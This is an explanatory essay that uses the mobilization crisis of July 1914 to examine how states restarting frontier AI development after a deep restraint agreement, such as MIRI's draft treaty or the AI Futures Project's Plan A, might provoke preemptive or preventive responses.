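# Mobilization in July 1914 and the Risk of a Race to Rebuild Frontier AI

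## Background: mobilization, AI restraint and reconstitution

Mobilization is the process by which a state calls up its reservists, equips them and moves its army to its wartime positions. Austria-Hungary, Russia, Germany and France all ordered it in late July and the first days of August 1914, and by 4 August all four and Britain were at war. Historians still disagree about whether mobilization helped to cause the war. Some argue that it did, because each army's first steps looked to neighboring states like the start of an attack and left them less time to decide how to respond. Others argue that governments chose to fight, and that the armies' schedules determined little more than when the war began.

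Some researchers want the United States and China to halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Under most versions of this proposal, the chips, data centers and engineers would remain during the halt. If a state put them back to work, its preparations might look like an attack and alarm its rival, much as a mobilizing army did in 1914. Whether they would depends largely on what the two kinds of preparation involve.

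### What a mass army needed in 1914

No great power could afford to keep its whole wartime army in uniform. All except Britain relied on conscription. Young men served for two or three years, then went home and remained liable for recall as reservists. When the order to mobilize came, these reservists reported to depots, collected boots, uniforms and rifles, and brought the peacetime units up to full strength. The armies also needed horses, about 715,000 in Germany and more than a million in Russia. A partial mobilization covered only some military districts, while a general mobilization covered the whole army.

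The next stage was concentration, in which the completed units moved by rail to assembly areas near the frontier. German planners had timetabled about 11,000 trains for this and the French about 7,000. According to the National Archives, every unit had to be ready at a given hour on a given day for a particular train, which itself ran to a fixed schedule. Railway companies threw civilian freight out of their boxcars to make room for soldiers, and guards went out to the bridges and railheads, HistoryNet recounts. A neighboring country could learn of most of this through its consuls and newspapers.

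Soldiers prized speed because they believed the side that finished mobilizing first could strike first and might win before the other was ready. The National Archives calls this belief universal, but the pressure it created differed between countries. Russia's planners knew that their army would take much longer to assemble than Germany's, and better timetables could not remove the delay caused by the country's size.

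### The alliances and the war plans

By 1914 the continental powers were divided into two groups. Germany and Austria-Hungary were allies, with Italy as a doubtful third partner. An 1892 military convention committed France and Russia to mobilize at once if Germany did. Britain had friendly understandings with France and Russia but no treaty that obliged it to fight for either. It had, however, joined the other powers in guaranteeing Belgium's neutrality.

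**Germany.** The general staff expected to fight France and Russia together. Alfred von Schlieffen, its chief until the end of 1905, proposed to send most of the army against France first, while Russia was still assembling, and to go around the French border fortresses through neutral territory. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (1914-1918-Online, 2021) records that his operational plans included violating both Belgian and Dutch neutrality. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, spared the Netherlands but kept the march through Belgium. The Belgian fortress city of Liège, which commanded the railways west, therefore became an objective for the first days of mobilization. Historians disagree about how far Schlieffen's papers amounted to a finished plan, and *Pre-war Military Planning* (Seligmann, 2019) describes the whole subject as one of great controversy. It is less disputed that the staff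 stopped updating its alternative plan, a main deployment in the east, in 1913 and so had only one current plan by the following summer.

**France.** Plan XVII was mainly a scheme for concentrating the army along the eastern frontier. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, meant to attack from there into Alsace and Lorraine, the provinces France had lost to Germany in 1871.

**Russia.** Plan 19 had two variants, one sending the main force against Austria-Hungary and the other against Germany. Both placed troops on both frontiers. The staff had no worked-out plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone.

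**Austria-Hungary.** The staff had one plan for a war against Serbia (Plan B, for the Balkans) and another for a war against Russia. About a dozen divisions formed a swing force that could join either front. Once its trains had left for one front, redirecting it to the other would be slow and disorderly.

Under these plans, the Russian, French and Austro-Hungarian armies could, at least in principle, finish concentrating their forces and then wait on their own soil. The German plan, however, went directly from mobilization to the invasion of a neutral country.

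### Three terms for the danger

Scholars of international politics use the term *security dilemma* for a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe, so that they respond in kind and the first state ends up no better off. For example, France had about 40 million people to Germany's 65 million, and its Three-Year Law of 1913 lengthened military service so that its army could keep up. The French saw the law as restoring a balance, but the German staff had to plan for a larger French army.

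*Crisis stability* is the condition in which neither side gains by moving first in a crisis. In theory, two nuclear powers have it if their missile submarines would survive any surprise attack, because the attacker would still suffer retaliation. It depends on the forces and on what leaders believe about them, and even hostile governments can have it.

Where it is missing, leaders may be tempted by *preemption*, which means moving first because they believe the other side is about to move. The usual example is Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had already massed in Sinai. A *preventive* attack is aimed at a more distant threat, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 that had yet to produce a weapon. People often use the two words interchangeably, but an attack on a threat years away needs a different justification from an attack on one hours away.

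### What an agreement to halt frontier AI might contain

A *deep restraint agreement* is one under which rival states halt or tightly cap frontier AI development and let each other verify compliance. No such agreement exists as of October 2026, and those who have proposed one openly acknowledge that it would be hard to reach. When one proposal appeared in July, Axios' *First look* (2026) listed the obstacles: a gridlocked Congress, an administration that had only recently accepted the idea of AI safety, and tension with China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped to write that proposal, has since pointed to one encouraging sign. He told Lawfare in August that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for governments to have the ability to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

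The most detailed legal text comes from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers expect that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold AI at roughly its present level, potentially for decades.

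Their draft would restrict AI through compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity on which AI depends. Training uses compute to make a model more capable by adjusting its internal numbers, while inference uses it to run the finished model for users. The draft would restrict training but let inference on existing models continue. It measures the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the whole run. A floating-point operation is one basic step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The draft measures the size of a group of chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip that can perform 989 trillion such operations a second at 16-bit precision.

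| What the draft measures | Level | Rule above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of a model that already exists | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training run | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| A cluster of chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Must sit in a monitored facility |

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so training a similar model would be illegal. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, reports that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, however, cost around $500,000 in 2025 and match the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule on chips would affect almost no private owners.

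The limit on chips reinforces the limit on training. Running at half their peak speed, sixteen H100s would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, while a data center with 100,000 of them would need less than six hours. An unmonitored cluster of the permitted size would therefore be of little use for cheating, and inspectors would have to look at the large data centers.

Thresholds of this kind become less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and could escape monitoring altogether. The draft therefore also restricts some research into AI methods. This is probably its most controversial feature, and Scher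 and colleagues say they are not excited about it.

The other leading proposal allows more AI progress and has a timetable. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that ended badly, published a sequel called *AI 2040*. It presents "Plan A", which the group calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had done nothing. AI dominates the American election of 2028, and in 2029 the new administration settles on a deal with China, according to the summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026).

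Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), sets out how the deal would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones (98.5 percent of them, by the project's estimate) and move them into data centers that both sides can audit. Training stops for a time. It resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the most gifted humans, and use those systems to work on making more powerful AI safe. Development restarts for the last time in 2040 and continues to superintelligence.

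That last date is flexible. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says that the story moves quickly in 2040 for the sake of the narrative, and that if the work really needed until 2100, it should have until 2100. The plan's main reason for not waiting indefinitely is that treaties collapse. The START agreements between Washington and Moscow limited nuclear arsenals for about three decades, and the last of them expired in 2026.

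Many people reject the premise of both proposals. According to Mowshowitz, the loudest objection to Plan A is that superintelligence is not coming any time soon, so there is nothing to slow down. Anyone who holds that view will find the rest of the problem hypothetical. Even for people who disagree, the problem is hypothetical in another sense, because it concerns the failure of an agreement that nobody has signed.

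### Reconstitution and breakout

*Reconstitution* means rebuilding a capability given up under an agreement. For AI it means restarting frontier development, for instance by switching chips from running existing models for customers to training a new one. Reconstitution doesn't have to break any rules. Both restarts in Plan A take place by consent, and the MIRI draft also allows for its restrictions to end once researchers have a years-long record of solving the relevant safety problems.

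*Breakout* is reconstitution in breach of an agreement, usually begun in secret. The AI Futures Project's planners assume a bad case in which China hides 1.5 percent of its chips from inspectors and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. Alexander reports that they calculate such a project would need more than a decade to yield a decisive advantage. A government that openly expelled the inspectors and took over its own monitored data centers would have far more chips to work with. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that measures for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, and that the coalition would have to respond to those with sanctions and, at the extreme, force.

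Their draft explicitly permits narrow cyber or military operations against a facility developing superintelligence if other methods have failed. MIRI says states that fear such a project are likely to act "preemptively", but a strike on a data center still years from building superintelligence would be preventive in the sense given above. Whether a strike is preemptive or preventive depends on the *response window*, the time a state has to respond to a rival's breakout before it can no longer restore its position.

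Scher and colleagues at MIRI worry that the terms they propose make this window too short. A country that kept its chips might be able to build superintelligence quickly once it decided to break the agreement, whereas one that had scrapped its chips and the factories that make them might need a decade or more to rebuild. They nonetheless chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would compensate for the shorter window.

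## How mobilization unfolded in July 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Some of the plotters had received weapons and training in Serbia, and the government in Vienna decided to use the murder to crush Serbia. On 5 and 6 July Germany promised support even if Russia intervened. Little then happened in public for more than two weeks, while the Austrians drafted their demands and waited for the French president to finish a state visit to Russia.

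Hamilton and Herwig (2004), in *Decisions for War, 1914–1917*, put the number of people who decided on war at between five and ten in each capital. The table gives the main steps in local time. St Petersburg was about an hour ahead of Berlin, which was an hour ahead of London.

| When | Step | When rivals knew | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July, 6 p.m. | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum | At once | 48 hours |
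| 25 July, 4 p.m. | Russia orders its Period Preparatory to War | Berlin, 26 or 27 July | No deadline |
| 25 July, 9:23 p.m. | Austria-Hungary orders mobilization against Serbia | Within a day | No deadline |
| 28 July, late morning | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | At once | None |
| 29 July, about midnight | Russia orders partial mobilization | Announced | Russia replaces the order 16 hours later |
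| 30 July, 4 p.m. | Russia decides on general mobilization | Berlin, 11:40 a.m. on 31 July | Germany acts 80 minutes after the news |
| 30 July, 4:55 p.m. | France orders its troops to stay back from the frontier | France tells Britain | No deadline |
| 31 July, 12:23 p.m. | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization | Same day | No deadline |
| 31 July, 1 p.m. | Germany proclaims imminent danger of war | Same day | No deadline |
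| 31 July, 7 p.m. | Germany asks France whether it will stay neutral | At once | 18 hours |
| 31 July, midnight | Germany gives Russia an ultimatum | At once | 12 hours |
| 1 August, 3:55 p.m. | France orders general mobilization | Same day | No deadline |
| 1 August, 5 p.m. | Germany orders general mobilization | Same day | No deadline |
| 1 August, 7 p.m. | Germany declares war on Russia | At once | None |
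| 2 August, 7 p.m. | Germany gives Belgium an ultimatum | At once | 12 hours |
| 3 August, evening | Germany declares war on France | At once | None |
| 4 August, 7 p.m. | Britain presents its ultimatum in Berlin | At once | 5 hours |

### Austria-Hungary against Serbia

The ultimatum of 23 July demanded, among other things, that Austrian officials take part in Serbia's inquiry into the murder. Van Evera argues in his lecture notes, *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*, that its drafters meant it to be impossible to accept. In a telegram reproduced by Project Rastko, a Russian diplomat in Belgrade reported on 24 July that Nikola Pašić, the Serbian prime minister, would answer on time, appeal to the powers and fight if he had to. Serbia ordered its own mobilization on the afternoon of the 25th. Pašić delivered the reply just before six, accepting most of the demands but refusing to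 let Austrian officials take part in the inquiry. The Austrian minister left Belgrade on the next train.

The mobilization order reached the Austrian army command less than three and a half hours after Serbia's reply. It named 27 July as the "alarm day" and 28 July as the first day of mobilization, and it covered about half the army. These troops could not attack Serbia until about 12 August. German leaders disliked the gap because it gave other governments two weeks to mediate, and Van Evera reports that they pressed Vienna to declare war at once. Austria-Hungary did so on 28 July and shelled Belgrade on the 29th. The city lay on the border, within range of guns already in place, so Austria-Hungary could shell it without waiting for the reservists.

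### Russia's Period Preparatory to War

Russia's ministers met on 24 July, before Serbia had answered. They agreed in principle to mobilize the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan military districts if Austria-Hungary attacked. This would have put thirteen army corps and about 1.1 million men on a war footing. On 25 July Tsar Nicholas II endorsed the decision and approved a second set of measures, the Period Preparatory to War, which began immediately.

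The army had only recently worked out these measures. According to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014), a commission under General Aleksandr Lukomsky drafted the regulation in 1912, and the Tsar approved it in March 1913. The drafters reasoned that a period of diplomatic tension always comes before fighting, and they wanted the army to use that time. The war, navy and foreign ministers first had to agree that war was inevitable. An emergency cabinet meeting then reviewed their judgment, and the Tsar made the final decision.

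Under the regulation, commanders brought regiments back from summer camp to their barracks, canceled leave and put guards on bridges and railway lines. In the frontier districts, they could also summon reservists for "training", buy horses, move covering troops up to the border and mine the harbors. These steps removed delays that would otherwise have followed the mobilization order, though they did not raise the mass army.

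Van Evera puts the order at 4 p.m. on 25 July, two hours before Serbia's deadline. The Russian government's public statement that day admitted only to "the greatest anxiety" about a dispute to which it could not remain indifferent. The officers in charge wanted secrecy. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) cites a Russian document of November 1912 that recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while preparations went ahead.

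The secrecy did not last. The Kaiser's personal representative at the Russian court saw the army break off its maneuvers near St Petersburg and promote its cadets to officers months early. German agents and consuls reported activity along the railways, and by 26 or 27 July officials in Berlin knew that something large was under way. When the German military attaché asked about the activity on the 26th, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the war minister, gave his word that he had called up no reservist and requisitioned no horse. He was denying only mobilization in the strict sense, and he left out most of what the army was doing.

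German observers could count trains and see guards on bridges, but they could not tell whether the Russians meant to deter Austria-Hungary, defend themselves or attack, since all three began with the same measures. The Russian leaders may not have agreed on the aim. Van Evera reports that Aleksandr Krivoshein, the agriculture minister, thought the preparations would frighten Germany away from war, while others already considered war unavoidable and wanted a head start.

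### The problem with a partial mobilization

The ministers who approved a four-district mobilization on 24 July did not know that the staff had no schedule for one. Van Evera writes that General Nikolai Yanushkevich, the chief of staff, failed to tell them. General Yuri Danilov, the quartermaster-general, knew the schedules far better but was away in the Caucasus. He returned on the 26th and objected strongly.

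One difficulty was where the armies were supposed to assemble. If Germany attacked France first, the staff planned to place four armies against Austria-Hungary, on a line running from Ivangorod and Lublin in Russian Poland southeast to Proskurov in Ukraine. Ivangorod and Lublin were in the Warsaw district, which the politicians had left out because it also bordered Germany and they didn't want to alarm Berlin. Without that district, the army would have had to give up the northern end of its front or improvise a new one.

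The reservists were another difficulty. Some regiments stationed in Poland filled their ranks with men from the Russian interior, so depots in the Moscow and Kazan districts served both the German and the Austrian fronts. If those depots sent everyone to the corps facing Austria-Hungary, some regiments on the German border would be short of men in a later general mobilization.

The railways were the hardest problem. In a general mobilization, every engine and carriage had to start the first day at an assigned station. If the staff spent several days sending thirteen corps southwest, much of the rolling stock would end up at the wrong end of the network. If the order for general mobilization came on the third or fourth day, the staff would have to stop the first movement, wait for it to finish, or write a new timetable during the crisis.

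According to Maurice Paléologue, the French ambassador, a Russian foreign ministry official told him on the night of 29 July that a partial mobilization would wreck the machinery for a general one, and that if Germany came in the next day, Russia could not defend its frontiers in Poland and East Prussia. Some historians doubt that a partial mobilization would have ruled out a general one as completely as the generals claimed. The Tsar and his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, could not check the claim because only the staff understood the timetables.

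### The Tsar's two changes of mind

On the morning of 29 July Nicholas signed two decrees, one for partial and one for general mobilization, as Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War* recounts. It was still undecided which would be issued. Sazonov had some reason to think Germany would tolerate partial mobilization, because Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, had said on 27 July that Germany would accept a Russian mobilization aimed only at Austria-Hungary.

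That evening the German ambassador, Friedrich von Pourtalès, brought a different message, that Germany would have to mobilize if Russia continued its military measures. Sazonov had assured Pourtalès that day that Russia was taking "no steps" against Germany, which Jervis and colleagues call certainly untrue. Sazonov now joined the generals in asking for general mobilization, and the Tsar agreed.

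General Sergei Dobrorolsky, head of the mobilization section, collected the signatures of three ministers and took the order to the central telegraph office at about nine. The operators had cleared the lines and were typing copies when Yanushkevich telephoned at about half past nine and told Dobrorolsky to stop. Nicholas had just read a telegram from his cousin, Kaiser Wilhelm II, appealing for restraint, and refused to be responsible for a slaughter. Around midnight Dobrorolsky's office sent the order for partial mobilization instead.

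That arrangement lasted sixteen hours. On 30 July Sazonov and the generals pressed the Tsar again. He held out for much of an afternoon meeting, speaking of the thousands of men he would be sending to their deaths, but gave way at about four. Sazonov telephoned Yanushkevich, who had promised to put his telephone out of action afterwards so that nobody could reach him if the Tsar changed his mind again.

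Van Evera lists what had convinced the Russians that war was coming: the German threat of the previous evening, Austria-Hungary's refusal to compromise, Russian officers' warnings about partial mobilization, and false reports that Germany had begun to mobilize. A Berlin newspaper, the *Lokal-Anzeiger*, printed one such report on 30 July. According to the chronology in *On This Day*, the German government denied it, but only after the Russian ambassador had had time to wire the news home.

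Russia did not publicly announce general mobilization on the 30th, but the next morning red posters calling up the reservists appeared in the streets, where Pourtalès could read them. His telegram reached Berlin about twenty hours after the Tsar's decision.

### How many days each army needed

Staff officers compared armies by how many days they would take to get ready. The table combines the Russian general staff's 1913 figures, as reported by 1914-1918-online, with the first day of general mobilization in each country. The French figure is the day the last main concentration trains actually ran. The dates in the final column come from counting forward from the first day of mobilization.

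| Army | First day of general mobilization | Days to readiness | Ready on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 31 July | 13–15 | 12–14 August |
| Germany | 2 August | 12 | 13 August |
| Austria-Hungary | 4 August | 16 | 19 August |
| France | 2 August | 17 | 18 August |

The Russian figure covers the main force in the west. Troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan would need up to 40 days. Even so, Russian mobilization had become much faster. In 1906, German intelligence estimated that the Russian army would take 30 days to mobilize. The Russians' own estimate was 16–18 days in 1911 and 13–15 days in 1913. The Russians also planned to attack before mobilization was complete.

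This threatened the German plan, which allowed six weeks to defeat France before turning east (Sass, 2014, *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*). A Russian army that could fight in the third week left Germany much less room for delay. By the staff's figures, Russia, starting two days before Germany, would be ready at about the same time. That estimate excludes the five days of preparatory measures Russia had already taken.

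### Berlin and Vienna, 28 to 31 July

Moltke, the German chief of staff, warned in a memorandum of 28 July that Germany's position was "becoming from day to day more unfavorable" while its probable opponents prepared (quoted by Jervis and colleagues). Yet Germany had taken few steps of its own. It had brought some troops back from training and posted railway guards, but it had no equivalent of Russia's long preparatory period.

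The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had encouraged Vienna for most of the month, but in telegrams sent at 2:55 and 3:00 a.m. on 30 July he urged the Austrians to occupy Belgrade, stop there and negotiate. Britain had just warned him that it would probably join a continental war, and he knew of Russia's partial mobilization.

His effort lasted about ten hours. Van Evera writes that Moltke walked uninvited into a meeting at 1 p.m. on the 30th and demanded that the effort end, then telegraphed Vienna an hour later to urge mobilization against Russia, promising that Germany would follow. The Austrians now had contradictory advice from the chancellor and the general. That evening, still unaware of the Tsar's decision, Bethmann agreed to decide by noon the next day whether Germany should begin mobilizing.

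At about seven the following morning Moltke telephoned the chief of staff of the army corps at Allenstein, near the Russian border, and asked whether Russia was mobilizing. The officer said he had thought so for days. The Russians had closed the frontier, and he had heard of red posters going up in a nearby town. Moltke told him to get one, because the meaning of earlier reports of Russian activity had been open to dispute and he wanted a document.

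Pourtalès's telegram arrived at 11:40 a.m., and at one o'clock the Kaiser proclaimed a "state of imminent danger of war". Officials imposed martial law, restricted civilian telephone and telegraph traffic and closed the borders, while troops guarded the railways and took up frontier positions. Reservists stayed home for the moment, but Bethmann informed Vienna that mobilization would probably follow within two days and that it would mean war.

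The ultimatum to Russia was less explicit and did not mention war. It demanded that Russia stop all military measures against Germany and Austria-Hungary within twelve hours. The Russian government's account, printed in *The July Crisis*, confirms that the deadline was midday on 1 August and that Germany threatened general mobilization if Russia did not comply. When Sazonov asked at midnight whether German mobilization would mean war, Pourtalès answered that it would not, but that the two countries would be extremely close to it.

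Sazonov replied that Russia could not halt its mobilization for technical reasons. The Tsar promised that his troops would take no provocative action while talks went on. A Russian army could keep such a promise, but the German plan did not allow a comparable wait. The deadline passed without the answer Berlin wanted, and Pourtalès handed over the declaration of war at about seven that evening.

*The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy, 1914–1918* records that Leopold Berchtold, Austria-Hungary's foreign minister, wanted his country and Germany to answer Russia's partial mobilization with full mobilization. But Austria-Hungary's swing force, which could be sent against either Serbia or Russia, was already heading for the Serbian front. The staff had expected that they could redirect it until 1 August without losing much time. When Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of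 staff, tried to do so, his railway officers warned of chaos. They let the troops travel south, unload and board trains again for Galicia, on the Russian front, where most arrived late in August.

### France keeps its troops back

The French president, Raymond Poincaré, and his prime minister, René Viviani, spent much of the crisis at sea on their way home from Russia and landed only on 29 July. While they were away, the army canceled leave and began bringing troops back to barracks. German intelligence noticed little of this before 28 July.

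On 30 July the French cabinet allowed some covering troops to move toward the frontier, on condition that they stay about ten kilometers behind it, depending on the terrain. The troops had to travel on foot or horseback rather than by train, and the order called up no reservists. The ministers wanted to prevent a stray patrol from starting a battle and to let Britain see which side attacked. Notes of the meeting, cited by Jervis and colleagues, record the wish to "let the Germans put themselves in the wrong".

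France gave its ally Russia less restrained advice. On the same day, according to Jervis and colleagues, the French urged Russia to continue its military preparations while claiming to be slowing them.

The ten-kilometer order made French intentions clearer but put the army at some disadvantage. Joffre, the French commander, accepted the order but not further delay in calling up the reserves. On 31 July he told the government that each day of delay would force him to assemble the army 15 to 20 kilometers farther back, abandoning that much territory. The cabinet let him send the rest of the covering force by rail that afternoon and approved general mobilization the next day, while keeping the ten-kilometer limit. The French mobilization order went out about 15 minutes before the Kaiser signed Germany's, allowing for the time difference. The government lifted the limit on 2 August, after German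 patrols had crossed the border.

### Why German mobilization led straight to Liège

Moltke had decided not to invade the Netherlands, so his two northernmost armies had only a narrow route west. Nearly 600,000 men had to pass between the Dutch border and the wooded hills of the Ardennes, and Liège lay in the middle of that gap. Twelve forts surrounded the city and its bridges over the Meuse.

Given a week or two, the Belgians could dig trenches between the forts at Liège, bring in more troops and prepare the bridges and tunnels for demolition. A regular siege might then hold up the whole German right wing. Moltke's staff therefore planned to take the city by surprise with six infantry brigades stationed close to the border. These would march at peacetime strength, without waiting for their reservists, while the main armies were still boarding their trains.

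Germany's war plan left little time for diplomacy. The first day of mobilization was 2 August. The brigades entered Belgium on 4 August, the third day, and attacked the forts at Liège on the night of the 5th. They took the city on the 7th, but the last forts held out until the 16th, by which time heavy siege guns had broken them. The general advance began on the 18th. If the Kaiser had mobilized and then opened talks, he would have had about two days to decide whether to violate Belgian neutrality or give up the surprise attack.

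Almost nobody outside the general staff knew this. Van Evera, drawing on the historians May and Williamson, reports that Bethmann, who was in charge of German diplomacy, learned of the planned attack on Liège only on 31 July, the day he sent the ultimatum to Russia. For most of the crisis, he did not know how soon mobilization would commit Germany to an invasion. The Russians and the British could hardly have known either.

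Belgium's precautions added to the hurry. It called up some of its reserves on 29 July, and the news reached Berlin at four that afternoon. Belgium meant to defend its neutrality against any attacker, but the call-up gave German officers who needed Liège almost undefended a reason to attack sooner.

### The Kaiser's attempt to turn the army east

Shortly after Kaiser Wilhelm signed the mobilization order on 1 August, a telegram arrived from his ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky. It suggested that if Germany did not attack France, Britain would stay neutral and guarantee that France did too. Wilhelm was delighted and told Moltke that the whole army could now simply march east against Russia.

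Moltke refused. By his own later account, he said that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. It took a full year to plan and could not be changed once settled. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men without supplies at the Russian border. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, the field marshal who had beaten France in 1870, would have given him a different answer.

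Germany had assigned seven armies to the west and one to the east. Food and ammunition were due at the same unloading stations as the troops. The railway staff had no current plan for sending the seven western armies east, so they would have needed new routes and new stations on the thinner eastern rail network. Moltke also believed that France would mobilize whatever Britain said, and that an army facing east would leave Germany open to attack from behind.

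As a compromise, they agreed that the trains would run west as planned and that the staff would move the troops east afterwards if France really stayed neutral. But the Kaiser also wanted to stop the plan's first operation, the seizure of Luxembourg's railways, which the 16th Division at Trier was due to begin that evening. He had an aide telephone Trier and order a halt. Moltke protested that he needed those railways, went back to his office in tears and refused to sign the written order. A small detachment had already crossed into Luxembourg and occupied a railway station, and a second party had to drive out and call it back.

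At about eleven that night the Kaiser sent for Moltke again. King George V had explained by telegram that there must have been a misunderstanding and that Britain had no such offer to make. The Kaiser told Moltke that he could now do as he liked, and the division went into Luxembourg after a halt of a few hours.

Hermann von Staabs, a general who had once headed the staff's railway section, disputed Moltke's claim that the change was impossible. In a 1925 book, he argued that the section could have moved four of the seven armies to the east by 15 August. Even if he was right, the move would have taken two weeks, and the Kaiser was asking for a decision the same evening.

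### Belgium and Britain

Moltke drafted the ultimatum to Belgium on 26 July, two days before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. A courier took it to the German legation in Brussels in a sealed envelope, and the German minister there delivered it on the evening of 2 August. In it, Germany claimed that France was about to march through Belgium and demanded free passage for German troops. King Albert and his ministers worked through the night and refused at seven the next morning.

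Britain had kept its fleet together after a test mobilization in July and began moving it to its war station on 29 July. The ships already had their crews, so this took hours, while the continental armies needed weeks. The cabinet remained divided over whether to fight. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, had warned Germany on the 29th, but according to Van Evera the government did not firmly decide until 3 August, the day Germany declared war on France.

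German troops crossed the Belgian border on the morning of 4 August. Britain demanded that Germany respect Belgian neutrality and gave it until midnight in Berlin, 11 p.m. in London, to reply. When no satisfactory answer came, Britain entered the war. Germany was then two nights into moving its troops by rail and still more than a week from having its main armies in place. Russia's invasion of East Prussia began on 17 August.

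## The view that mobilization schedules pushed the powers into war

The best-known statement of this view comes from the British historian A. J. P. Taylor, who said the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". The line introduces Derrick's talk *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. In a 1963 history of the war, Taylor also wrote that the great armies, which governments had built up for security, "carried the nations to war by their own weight" (quoted in WIST, 2021, an online collection of quotations).

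In *War by Timetable*, a short illustrated book of 1969, Taylor accepted that industrial rivalry, colonies and territorial claims had already created the conditions for a general war. He argued that a specific flaw in the war plans, above all Germany's, then made it unavoidable. "The deterrent failed to deter", he wrote, adding that readers who liked a contemporary moral could find one there. He was writing during the Cold War, when nuclear forces were meant to keep the peace by making an attack look hopeless, as mass armies had been before 1914.

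Taylor's claim that railway timetables forced the powers into war is wrong if taken literally. The Tsar stopped a general mobilization as the clerks were typing the telegrams, and the Kaiser delayed the division bound for Luxembourg by several hours. Ham points out in *War by train timetable* that stopping trains already on their way would have been difficult but technically possible. In his account, the difficulty was mainly that their departure would set the enemy's trains moving too. A defensible version of Taylor's claim therefore has to explain why leaders thought it too dangerous to halt trains they could still have stopped.

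In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, wrote that in 1914 a country only preparing for war took the same steps as one about to start it, so an enemy could not tell the two apart. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints long extracts from the book. Schelling took his facts about 1914 from historians and contributed reasoning rather than new evidence. A leader who wanted peace might mobilize anyway because he expected to gain by being first, because he had no smaller step to order, or because stopping halfway looked worse than carrying on. The evidence differs for each of these reasons, though people often group them together as "the timetables".

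### The gain from moving first

*The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) provides the fullest evidence on the value of being first. Van Evera argues that soldiers and civilians across Europe believed attackers had the advantage in war, even though machine guns, barbed wire, quick-firing rifles and railways had given it to defenders. He calls this belief the cult of the offensive.

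Some of the reasoning behind it was very poor. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, used arithmetic to argue that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. Foch didn't account for the attackers having to cross open ground while the defenders shoot from behind cover.

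The belief that attackers had the advantage made short delays look dangerous. An army that mobilizes two days late can still hold its trenches if defenders have the advantage, but if attackers have it, two days of extra strength might win the other side a province. Van Evera breaks the incentive to go first into three parts: how secretly a state can act, how far the secret start shifts the balance of forces, and how much territory that shift would let the state take or hold. If any of these is zero, the state gains nothing by going first.

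He then collects leaders' statements about delay, most of which measured it in days or hours. Conrad, the Austrian chief of staff, feared that the Russians would strike his army in Galicia while it was deploying. Moltke told the Austrians on 30 July that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". Yanushkevich warned Sazonov that Russia might lose the war "before we had time to unsheath our sword". On 1 August, Bethmann told one of his ambassadors that falling behind Russia would leave East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia, at the Russians' mercy. Eyre Crowe, a British official, thought that once Germany began to mobilize, France could not wait even a fraction of a day.

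Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, disagreed. He thought Germany could safely mobilize two or three days after Russia because it would still finish sooner, though he was less relaxed about delay at other times. Generals who want an order signed also have reason to make delay sound fatal, and by then Bethmann was explaining a decision that had already been made. Van Evera admits that the direct testimony is patchy and that he has to infer motives from circumstances.

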